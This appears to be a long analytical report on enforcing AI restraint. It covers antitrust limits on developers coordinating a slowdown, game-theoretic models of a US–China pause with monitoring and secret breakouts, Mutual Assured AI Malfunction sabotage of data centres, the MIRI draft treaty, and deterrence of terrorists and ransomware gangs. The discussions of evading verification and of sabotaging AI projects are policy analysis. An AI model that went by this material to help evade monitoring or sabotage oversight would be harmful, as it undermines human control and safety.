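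The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Giving his personal opinion, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time,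 because both could protect them from new competitors.

Officials have been sceptical but have not formally refused. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with concerns. The department was considering new guidance. Since 2014, official policy has been that companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning would probably cover information about dangerous flaws in AI models, but it does not clearly cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

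Opinion outside the government is similar. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert doubted that, given the engineers' case, the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition.

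Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed the essay by Anthropic's Amodei. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to collective restraint, a "shortcut" in the words quoted by Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

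Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to start work. But the lawsuit may discourage the companies from making their promises specific enough to enforce. A developer could also risk a much larger penalty for helping to enforce a joint slowdown than for ignoring its own safety framework. A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

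The companies can avoid most of this risk if the government sets the rules. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation, according to ETV Bharat. Embedded evaluators are also relatively safe, because each company can admit them without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

### Can public self-regulation work?

The Cato Institute makes the best case for the Accord. Companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes, and auditors may find flaws before anyone is hurt. Written controls and audits would help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake. Because the promises are public, the FTC can punish companies that break them. But Cato also asks who will decide whether controls are "robust", what sanctions the government may impose, and what happens when a new developer never signs.

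The former CFIUS negotiator applies the stricter standard that the law sets for his committee's agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He thinks the Accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create these conditions and does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives. Gallagher adds that audits achieve little when companies write the rules themselves. She prefers the system for financial accounts, in which an independent board sets the standards under a federal regulator. She also cites Dean Ball's opposing argument that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to write good technical standards. An expert board could revise its standards faster than a legislature, but it would still need a regulator willing to punish companies that ignore them.

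Both sides rely on enforcement from outside the signatories. Cato's argument depends on the FTC, and Han and colleagues' voluntary promises work only because violators face sanctions. They disagree mainly about whether existing sanctions are enough. The record of earlier promises suggests they are not, since three companies explained away apparent breaches without any known penalty.

The Accord's deadlines could improve on this record, but only for part of what the companies promised. If a company claims to have an auditor and has none, the FTC could bring a fairly simple case. But a company that hires a lenient auditor and adopts minimum standards it already meets will have kept every dated promise.

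## Enforcing agreements between governments to restrain AI

Unlike developers, a government can order every AI company on its territory to slow down, and can fine or close those that refuse. No company risks an antitrust suit by obeying. But foreign ones can carry on, so a country that restrains only its own companies may lose its lead. A government that wants restraint therefore has a reason to seek an agreement that binds its rivals too.

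Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely.

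A domestic rule can even backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race between a leading country and a less careful one six months behind. The chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both go at full speed, and rises to 97 percent if the leader alone caps its monthly risk. The cap slows the leader most when its AI is nearly complete and most dangerous, so the follower catches up at the same dangerous stage. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast.

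In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that racing should tempt governments as much as its advocates think. In the advocates' view, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely and the winner may be unable to dominate the others. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, although it still prefers to race against one that doesn't. Governments that accepted these lower payoffs would need reassurance about each other more than threats, but an agreement also has to hold if one of them doesn't accept them.

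In that case, punishment may come too late, because a country that secretly advances could gain a lead that lets it ignore any later penalty, as in the successful breakout in the five-party example. The other parties may also be unable to take back the gain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a country may have no way of proving to others that it has deleted every copy of a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The other parties therefore have to act before the defector finishes.

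### A pause between two countries

In Gan's model, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Its progress slows as the gap closes because most of that progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn.

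Each country can comply or secretly advance. Survival is worth 1 to each, and control over the most advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless only one of them advances.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
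| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country's payoff is its chance of surviving times the value of surviving, minus the cost. If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0.

With monitoring, a country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other discovers it too late, and 1.0 if the other discovers it in time and restarts its own programme. If p is the chance of timely discovery, breaking out has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p, so it is no better than complying once p reaches 0.32. A fairly low chance is enough because timely discovery lowers the defector's payoff by 2.2, while success brings only 0.7 more than compliance.

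If monitors make m discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one during a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, an average of one discovery every 31 months (m = 0.0319) is enough to deter.

Restarting is a credible response to a breach because the country that discovers it gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. Racing costs more and raises the risk of catastrophe, which together take away 0.8, but it wins back half of the control over AI, worth 1.2 after allowing for that risk. The injured country can restart without anyone's help, so second-order free riding is not a problem.

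A country that discovers a violation would still be tempted to forgive it, however, because both countries would do better by resuming the pause than by racing. The pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and racing is worth 1.0. Farrell and Maskin showed how the prospect of forgiveness weakens a threat to punish. Gan rules out forgiveness by assuming that a country can't stop advancing once it has started.

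### Why the agreement runs out of time

Chips keep accumulating during the pause. In the example, installed computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts after two years has 16 times as much as one that starts immediately. The later programme closes the same gap faster, even though neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

A shorter window requires more frequent discoveries, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of discovery. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.0556 discoveries a month.

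| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9 the window is shorter than 6.9 months, and the payoff from pausing falls below the 1.0 that each country gets from racing. Enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would think the monitoring worthwhile.

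The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
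| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

At half the monitoring cost, the agreement holds for as long as a breakout could succeed before the pause's planned end at month 36. The last row would apply to the United States and China if China overcame its disadvantage in chips. If both countries stopped adding computing power, the window would no longer shrink.

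### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. For the agreement to hold, a race has to be dangerous enough to make a pause worthwhile, but not so dangerous that nobody would restart. The result changes greatly when the catastrophe risks are taken from Gan's own simulation, which puts them at 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. At first, restarting is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race easier to survive, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, pausing is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

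Even with the original payoffs, the model shows only that an agreement is possible. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so both governments will race if each expects the other to, no matter how good the monitoring is.

If monitoring is barely strong enough to deter a breakout, a government that tries one anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries used everything they gain from the pause to fund monitoring, they would discover fewer than half of all breakouts within the 12-month window. A leader who misjudges the odds could therefore do great damage.

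In another respect, Gan's model may be too pessimistic. It treats a leading country's position as lost once the follower overtakes it. But in the simulation, a leader that goes all 36 months without responding and then restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level first. In this example, a breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead can cause lasting harm.

### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

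Countries that punish a breach by restarting their own AI programmes give up the restraint that the agreement was supposed to secure, and only countries with such programmes can do it. Sanctions would let the countries that kept to the agreement continue pausing, but sanctions are slow. Even the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran took 30 days after the European governments invoked it. In Gan's example, a one-month delay shortens the agreement by four months.

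Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a possible baseline, but they think enforcement would have to be very strong where the prize could be dominance over everyone else. They see "a paucity of concrete proposals" for such enforcement.

Cutting off a defector's chip supply would directly hinder its AI development. According to MIRI, US companies design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential to making them. But a defector would keep the chips it already had. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by only 1.3 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, for example through better security, adds 2.9 months.

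Scher and colleagues suggest two faster methods. The United States and China could install switches in their large chip clusters that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could also make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their use. Either method could take effect within the response window. However, each government would have to trust its rival not to disable the chips of a country that had kept the agreement, and Scher and colleagues left both methods out of their draft.

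### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without any agreement. They expected powerful states to sabotage a rival's AI project before it brought a decisive advantage, and thought that fear of this could restrain each state. States would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

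In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that the threat is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most developers have lax security, and the chip supply is fragile. Their main red line is AI research done entirely by AI, which could produce a very large lead.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage may give it no reason to stop. Any policy that denies an aggressor its gains without punishing it further has this weakness. Unless sabotage is certain to work, a state that risks losing only the project still has a reason to continue.

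Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attempt brings other losses. The defector has to spend heavily on protecting its project, and by refusing to negotiate, it reveals hostile intentions that would justify harsher measures. These losses add to the penalty, but they would have to be very large to offset a chance of world dominance.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also questions how often sabotage would work. Developers can restore the last good version of a model after an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In a small number of war games, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but stopped neither. To deter a determined rival, states would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a higher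 risk of war.

Another problem raised by the war games is that constant sabotage between rivals would also hurt a government that holds back, giving it less reason to hold back. Miller described the same weakness in nonproliferation sanctions that continue after the target complies.

The two sides also disagree about the red line. MIRI warns that automated research could advance too quickly for others to respond, and that AI takes over research so gradually that no single step clearly crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals would have months or years to respond under most projections, and that deterrence can work with vague lines. Both sides accept that clearer and earlier lines would help. MIRI suggests drawing them at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which other countries can observe much more easily than research progress.

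### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft sets such limits. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s may operate only in a monitored facility. The draft also prohibits research into more capable AI and better chips, which would slow Gan's clock but not stop it, since factories could keep making existing chips.

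A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the accused country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

Members could still respond if an inspection were blocked, because the draft lets any member act alone, just as one party was enough to trigger the Iranian snapback. If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Unless time is short, it must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also announce what would end the attack and stop once the threat is gone. The council reviews the action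 afterwards.

Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. This promise addresses a real problem, since cooperation collapsed in Nikiforakis's experiment when players could punish their punishers. But a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep the promise while missiles hit its data centres.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. Without this rule, a country could withdraw lawfully and then use its chips to develop the AI that the agreement restricts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

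### Countries that do not join

An agreement between the United States and China could still fail because of a third country. The draft therefore rewards countries that join and puts pressure on those that stay out. Members would share computing power for permitted uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. They would deny chips to nonmembers and could ban imports of nonmembers' AI services.

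MIRI expects this to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement and find ways to train AI with fewer chips. MIRI also warns that if members with their own chips are not certain they can stop an outsider's project, they may abandon the agreement and race too.

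The draft still allows sabotage and force against countries that never join. But such a country breaks no promise by training a large model, so other governments may regard an attack on it as aggression rather than enforcement. It does have territory and trade to lose, unlike some groups that no state can bind.

### Would leaders carry out the threats?

Scher and colleagues' precedents for using force include Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of whether Washington would bomb a Chinese data centre or Beijing an American one. The threat of force is less credible between the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most, than against weak countries outside the agreement.

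Hendrycks and Khoja expect leaders to act because a rival's superintelligence could threaten their country's survival. They add that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare cyberattacks against them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if governments already believe that AI beyond a certain point is extremely dangerous or would give its owner a decisive advantage. A leader who doubts both has little reason to make the threat or to take it seriously. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

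The threats could also cause the war they are supposed to prevent. As AI projects become better protected against hacking, missiles may be the only effective option left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that risks nuclear war by firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training an advanced model there. Rehman and his colleagues also warn of premature attacks.

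Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. A nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop its rivals. Clear warnings and gradual escalation would give it alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, but cannot say whether it does so more than deterrence. That probably depends on how good each side's information is.

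### How faster verification could help

A government that discovers a breach early has time to try a warning, an inspection and sanctions before it considers force, but if it discovers the breach late, only drastic measures can work in time. Reliable inspections can also show that a suspicious site is harmless and so prevent an attack based on poor intelligence.

Detecting violations accurately matters as much as detecting them quickly. Gan assumes that every discovery is genuine. Suppose instead there is a one-in-ten chance that a false alarm will set off a race between two complying countries. The pause is then worth 2.35 rather than 2.5, and the chance of discovery needed for deterrence rises from 32 to 39 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the agreement fails before month 8 instead of after month 18.9.

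Hendrycks and Khoja believe that deterrence can lead to better verification. States would rely on spying at first and use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because states need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The objection is weaker for large data centres than for the research inside them, because spies and satellites can find the data centres without the owner's help.

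Inspections also reveal secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this security risk, so they may be too low. Barnett expects that some governments would refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, where a secret programme would be hardest to rule out.

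Progress in research makes verification harder each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the slowest rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. After six years it would need 14, fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside some organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that tracking many of them is feasible. They are less confident about detecting small groups pursuing a different approach to AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

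## Why the logic often fails against non-state actors

The threats described so far target governments and companies that have something they want to keep. Non-state actors are organisations or people other than governments, from large companies to anonymous criminal groups, and many have little that others can threaten. A small group working on ordinary computers would be hard for inspectors to find and for governments to threaten.

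### What the target of a threat must be like

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm something the target values. It works only if the target meets five conditions:

- Others can identify it and reach it.
- It can lose something that matters more to it than what it would gain.
- It expects others to spare it if it complies.
- It controls its own members.
- It values the future.

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) discusses versions of the first three conditions. Governments usually meet all five, but clandestine groups can lack any one of them.

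Critics of deterrence often say that terrorists have no "return address" at which a state could retaliate. The same is true of many ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. The victim may know only an invented name, and many gangs work from countries that won't extradite them. Even when an attacker is known, the threat of prison or death means little to someone who has decided to die.

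Governments also often intend to destroy a terrorist group whatever it does, and a group that expects this has little reason to hold back. Miller described a similar problem with sanctions, which lose their force when they continue after a country complies.

A group's leaders may want to comply but be unable to stop a breakaway faction. If a government punishes the leaders for the faction's attacks, this has the same effect as a false alarm. Keeping their word then protects the leaders less, so deterring them takes a heavier penalty.

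Criminals who can change their name have less reason to protect its reputation. The ransomware group ALPHV reportedly received a $22 million ransom from the American company Change Healthcare in 2024, kept the share owed to the hacker who had carried out the attack, and shut down. The FBI had already linked many of its developers to an earlier gang, DarkSide, which disappeared after its attack on a major American fuel pipeline in 2021.

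Most such groups are also not parties to the agreement that others want to protect. A terrorist group that uses nerve gas has not defected from the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it never joined. It receives no benefits from the convention that members could withhold, so they can penalize it only through punishment that also burdens them. Ceasefires and peace agreements are exceptions, because armed groups do make promises in them.

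### Threatening the cause

Sin (2024) writes in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that most work on deterring terrorists began as a reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration had declared that deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that deterrence requires only that costs and benefits sufficiently influence a group's decisions, and that terrorist groups generally choose their methods to advance their goals. Even someone willing to die for a cause wants it to succeed, so a state can threaten the cause.

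The United States could do this because most groups on its terrorist list cared mainly about local conflicts in which the United States had little stake. It could offer to stay out of a group's conflict if the group refused to work with al-Qaeda, and threaten to help its enemies if the group cooperated. Attacking every group would give them all a reason to work together.

Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. It had let al-Qaeda and the Southeast Asian network Jemaah Islamiah use its camps. After 2001 the United States threatened to put the MILF on its terrorist list and to withdraw $30 million in aid to the MILF's region, while the Philippine government negotiated with the group. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it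 later gave the army intelligence on other armed groups.

Force achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that lived largely off ransoms. In 2002 about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island. But the two groups wanted different things, so the contrast is weak evidence of which method works better against the same opponent.

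Later events are also mixed evidence. The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders went on to run an autonomous region. But fighters who opposed the talks had broken away. In a 2015 raid, Philippine police found a leading Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker in an area where both the breakaway fighters and the MILF operated. Forty-four officers died in the raid, some while fighting the MILF.

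A state can also tolerate some violence to prevent worse. In 1996 the Lebanese movement Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. A few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel responded with a month-long war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had expected such a response.

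Hezbollah mostly stayed out of Israel's war in Gaza in 2008–09. It governed territory and had supporters to protect, so it had more to lose than a group in hiding. But it started firing at Israel again in October 2023, when it had many more rockets than during their 2006 war. Trager and Zagorcheva warn of such "temporary deterrence", in which a group holds back while it prepares for a larger attack.

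They also suggest that a state that cannot fight several groups at once can deter them by threatening to concentrate on whichever is most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to be less violent than the others. Something similar happened after the pipeline attack in 2021, when the ransomware gang REvil announced that it would no longer allow attacks on hospitals, schools or governments. But within weeks its hackers attacked one of the world's largest meat producers.

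### Denying success and pressing supporters

Deterrence by denial means convincing potential attackers that they will fail or gain nothing. It reduces the gain, g, in the formula for the necessary penalty, so it can work even when nobody knows who the attacker is.

Protecting some targets may lead attackers to choose easier ones. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less well protected than those in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva take this choice as evidence that protection works, because it kept al-Qaeda away from more valuable targets, but the bombs killed more than 200 people. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates also tried to blow up aircraft in 2006, 2009 and 2010, although airports were already heavily guarded. All three plots failed, so the security measures may have prevented success without deterring the attempts.

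A large attack also needs people to finance it, supply it and shelter those who carry it out. These supporters are often easier to find than the attackers and less committed to the cause. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening them early, while the plan's success is still uncertain. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 and faces a one-in-four chance of punishment. If the plan has a 10 percent chance of success, a penalty above 40 deters the financier. Once the chance of success reaches 80 percent, the penalty has to exceed 320.

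Threats against host governments have a mixed record. In 1998 Turkey moved troops to the Syrian border and threatened to invade unless Syria stopped sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Syria expelled him, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya the following year. But in 2001 the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden and lost control of Afghanistan within three months. Syria had little in common with the PKK beyond a dispute with Turkey, whereas the Taliban relied on al-Qaeda and shared much of its ideology.

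### House demolitions in the Palestinian territories

During the second Palestinian uprising, Israel tried to give suicide attackers something to lose by demolishing their homes, which hurt the relatives they left behind. It also demolished the homes of people it suspected of helping them. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared these punitive demolitions with precautionary ones, in which the army destroyed houses because of their location, such as those along Gaza's border with Egypt.

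The study used data on 150 suicide attackers from October 2000 to December 2005. For each of 16 districts, it tested whether demolitions in one month predicted how many attackers came from that district in the next. It controlled for lasting differences between districts and for yearly changes in violence.

| Israeli measure | Change in suicide attackers from the same district |
|---|---|
| Punitive demolitions | 11.7% fewer |
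| Precautionary demolitions | 48.7% more |
| Curfews | More |
| Targeted killings | No clear effect |

The percentages are for an increase of one standard deviation, which for punitive demolitions is about two houses a month. The figure for precautionary demolitions is less reliable because the data cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were just 28 suicide attackers. Almost all the 1,172 houses were in Gaza, so the result may not apply to the West Bank.

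Punitive demolitions prevented few suicide attackers compared with the number of people they made homeless. In an average district, which produced one attacker about every seven months, the army had to demolish more than 100 houses, home to more than 700 people, to prevent one attacker in the following month. In a district that produced one every two months, it had to demolish about 34 houses.

The deterrent effect of demolitions faded after about a month, and demolitions in one district did not detectably deter attackers from other districts in the region. If people had been responding to the policy itself, the effect should have been wider, because the army applied it everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that potential attackers may be short-sighted. Perhaps seeing a demolition made punishment seem more likely for a while.

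The study covers only suicide attacks, so it does not rule out an increase in other violence. Human rights groups argue that the policy is a war crime because it punishes people for what their relatives did. Israel's Supreme Court repeatedly declined to stop it.

### British measures in Northern Ireland

The evidence from Northern Ireland is less favourable to punishment. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines six British measures against Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992. It uses a model to estimate whether new attacks became more or less likely after each one.

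Three British measures increased the risk of attacks, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Britain detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial, it began treating jailed members of armed groups as ordinary criminals, and its soldiers shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar in 1988. Two other measures had no detectable effect.

Only Operation Motorman in 1972 reduced the risk. More than 30,000 troops took part, and they entered areas of Belfast and Londonderry that the IRA had closed to the police and army. This deprived the IRA of places to operate from, so it is better evidence for denial than for punishment. Each measure was introduced only once, in a conflict where much else was changing, so the model can't fully separate its effect from those of other events.

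Benmelech and colleagues conclude that selective violence works and indiscriminate violence backfires. The British detentions fit this conclusion because they included many people with no connection to the IRA. But LaFree and colleagues found more attacks after the Gibraltar shootings, which targeted three IRA members preparing a bombing. Israel's targeted killings were also selective and had no clear effect. Selecting the right target seems to help, but it is not enough. How a group's supporters view the punishment probably matters too.

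### Rewards for holding back

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, argue that states should consider rewarding restraint as well as punishing terrorism. They compared repressive and conciliatory Israeli actions with later Palestinian attacks from 1987 to 2004, using a dataset of 6,070 actions, according to Weiner (2012). More repression was followed by more attacks, and more conciliation by fewer, though with a delay. Both effects were particularly clear when the actions affected the general Palestinian population.

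This result is consistent with deterrence theory. A curfew punishes people who have done nothing, so it reduces what they gain by holding back, while a concession that Israel can later withdraw gives them something to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva make a similar distinction when they doubt that releasing prisoners gives a state any leverage over a highly motivated group, because the state cannot easily threaten to take that concession back.

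The results are correlations, however, and governments may be more willing to make concessions when they already expect violence to fall. The data also come from news reports, and Alimi and Maney object in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence* that Israeli authorities publicised conciliatory actions and tried to conceal repressive ones. Alimi and Maney instead used declassified security records from 1987 to 1992, which they expected to show the balance between the two more accurately.

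### Refusing one group to deter others

Governments also refuse demands from one group because other groups are watching. Barbara Walter found that governments facing demands for self-rule were less willing to compromise when more groups might make similar demands later, and that groups were more likely to demand self-rule when the government had given in to an earlier group.

Erika Forsberg, by contrast, found no evidence in worldwide data from 1989 to 2004 that territorial concessions to one group led to armed conflict with others. The two results are compatible if concessions encourage groups to make demands but rarely to start wars. Concessions may also satisfy some groups before they take up arms.

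The same argument underlies the American policy of making no concessions to kidnappers. In principle, kidnappers who know they will get nothing should stop taking hostages. But once they have one, refusing may get the hostage killed. Many governments therefore say they never pay, then pay in secret. In 2004 the Philippines withdrew its troops from Iraq to save a Filipino hostage, who was then released (Kydd and Walter 2006).

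Two studies of these policies appear to disagree:

- Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to between 64 and 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013.
- The think tank New America examined almost 1,200 kidnappings of Westerners since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how often kidnappers took its citizens. Among hostages of jihadist groups, about four in five from EU countries went free, compared with one in four Americans.

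Both could be right if kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach. Paying a ransom then encourages the kidnapping of foreigners of every nationality. Refusing protects all foreigners a little, but the refusing country's own hostages bear most of the risk. Governments therefore have a reason to pay and let others refuse. This second-order free riding would explain why so many governments pay.

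Bans on ransomware payments follow the same reasoning. In 2021 North Carolina banned its public agencies from paying, and Florida did the same in 2022. In 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The two American bans are a weak test because they apply to few victims, and criminals who pick targets for their poor security may not know or care about state law.

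Voluntary refusals to pay hint at what a wider ban might do. According to the analytics company Chainalysis, ransomware payments fell by about a third in 2024, to roughly $814 million, as more victims refused to pay. But gangs listed more victims on their websites than in any earlier year, so lower earnings had not yet reduced the number of attacks. The gangs may have attacked more victims to make up for the lost income.

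Police have had some success by attacking a gang's reputation with its victims and partners. In 2024 an international operation took over the website of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, and found data that victims had paid to have deleted. Victims have less reason to pay a gang that breaks its promises, so a criminal group that wants to keep its name does have something to lose.

### Groups that want the punishment

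A spoiler is a group that tries to wreck an agreement between others. Threatening a spoiler with retaliation can encourage it to attack, because retaliation may be what it wants. Kydd and Walter showed in 2002 that Palestinian extremists often attacked when peace with Israel seemed closest. They argue that an attack makes Israelis doubt whether the moderate Palestinian leaders they are negotiating with can be trusted to stop the violence.

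Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its moderate partners are sincere, and will leave the agreement if its estimate falls below 60 percent. Extremists succeed in attacking 30 percent of the time if the moderates are sincere and try to stop them, and 80 percent of the time if the moderates don't try. After one successful attack, the government's estimate falls to 47 percent and it abandons the agreement, even if the moderates did everything they could.

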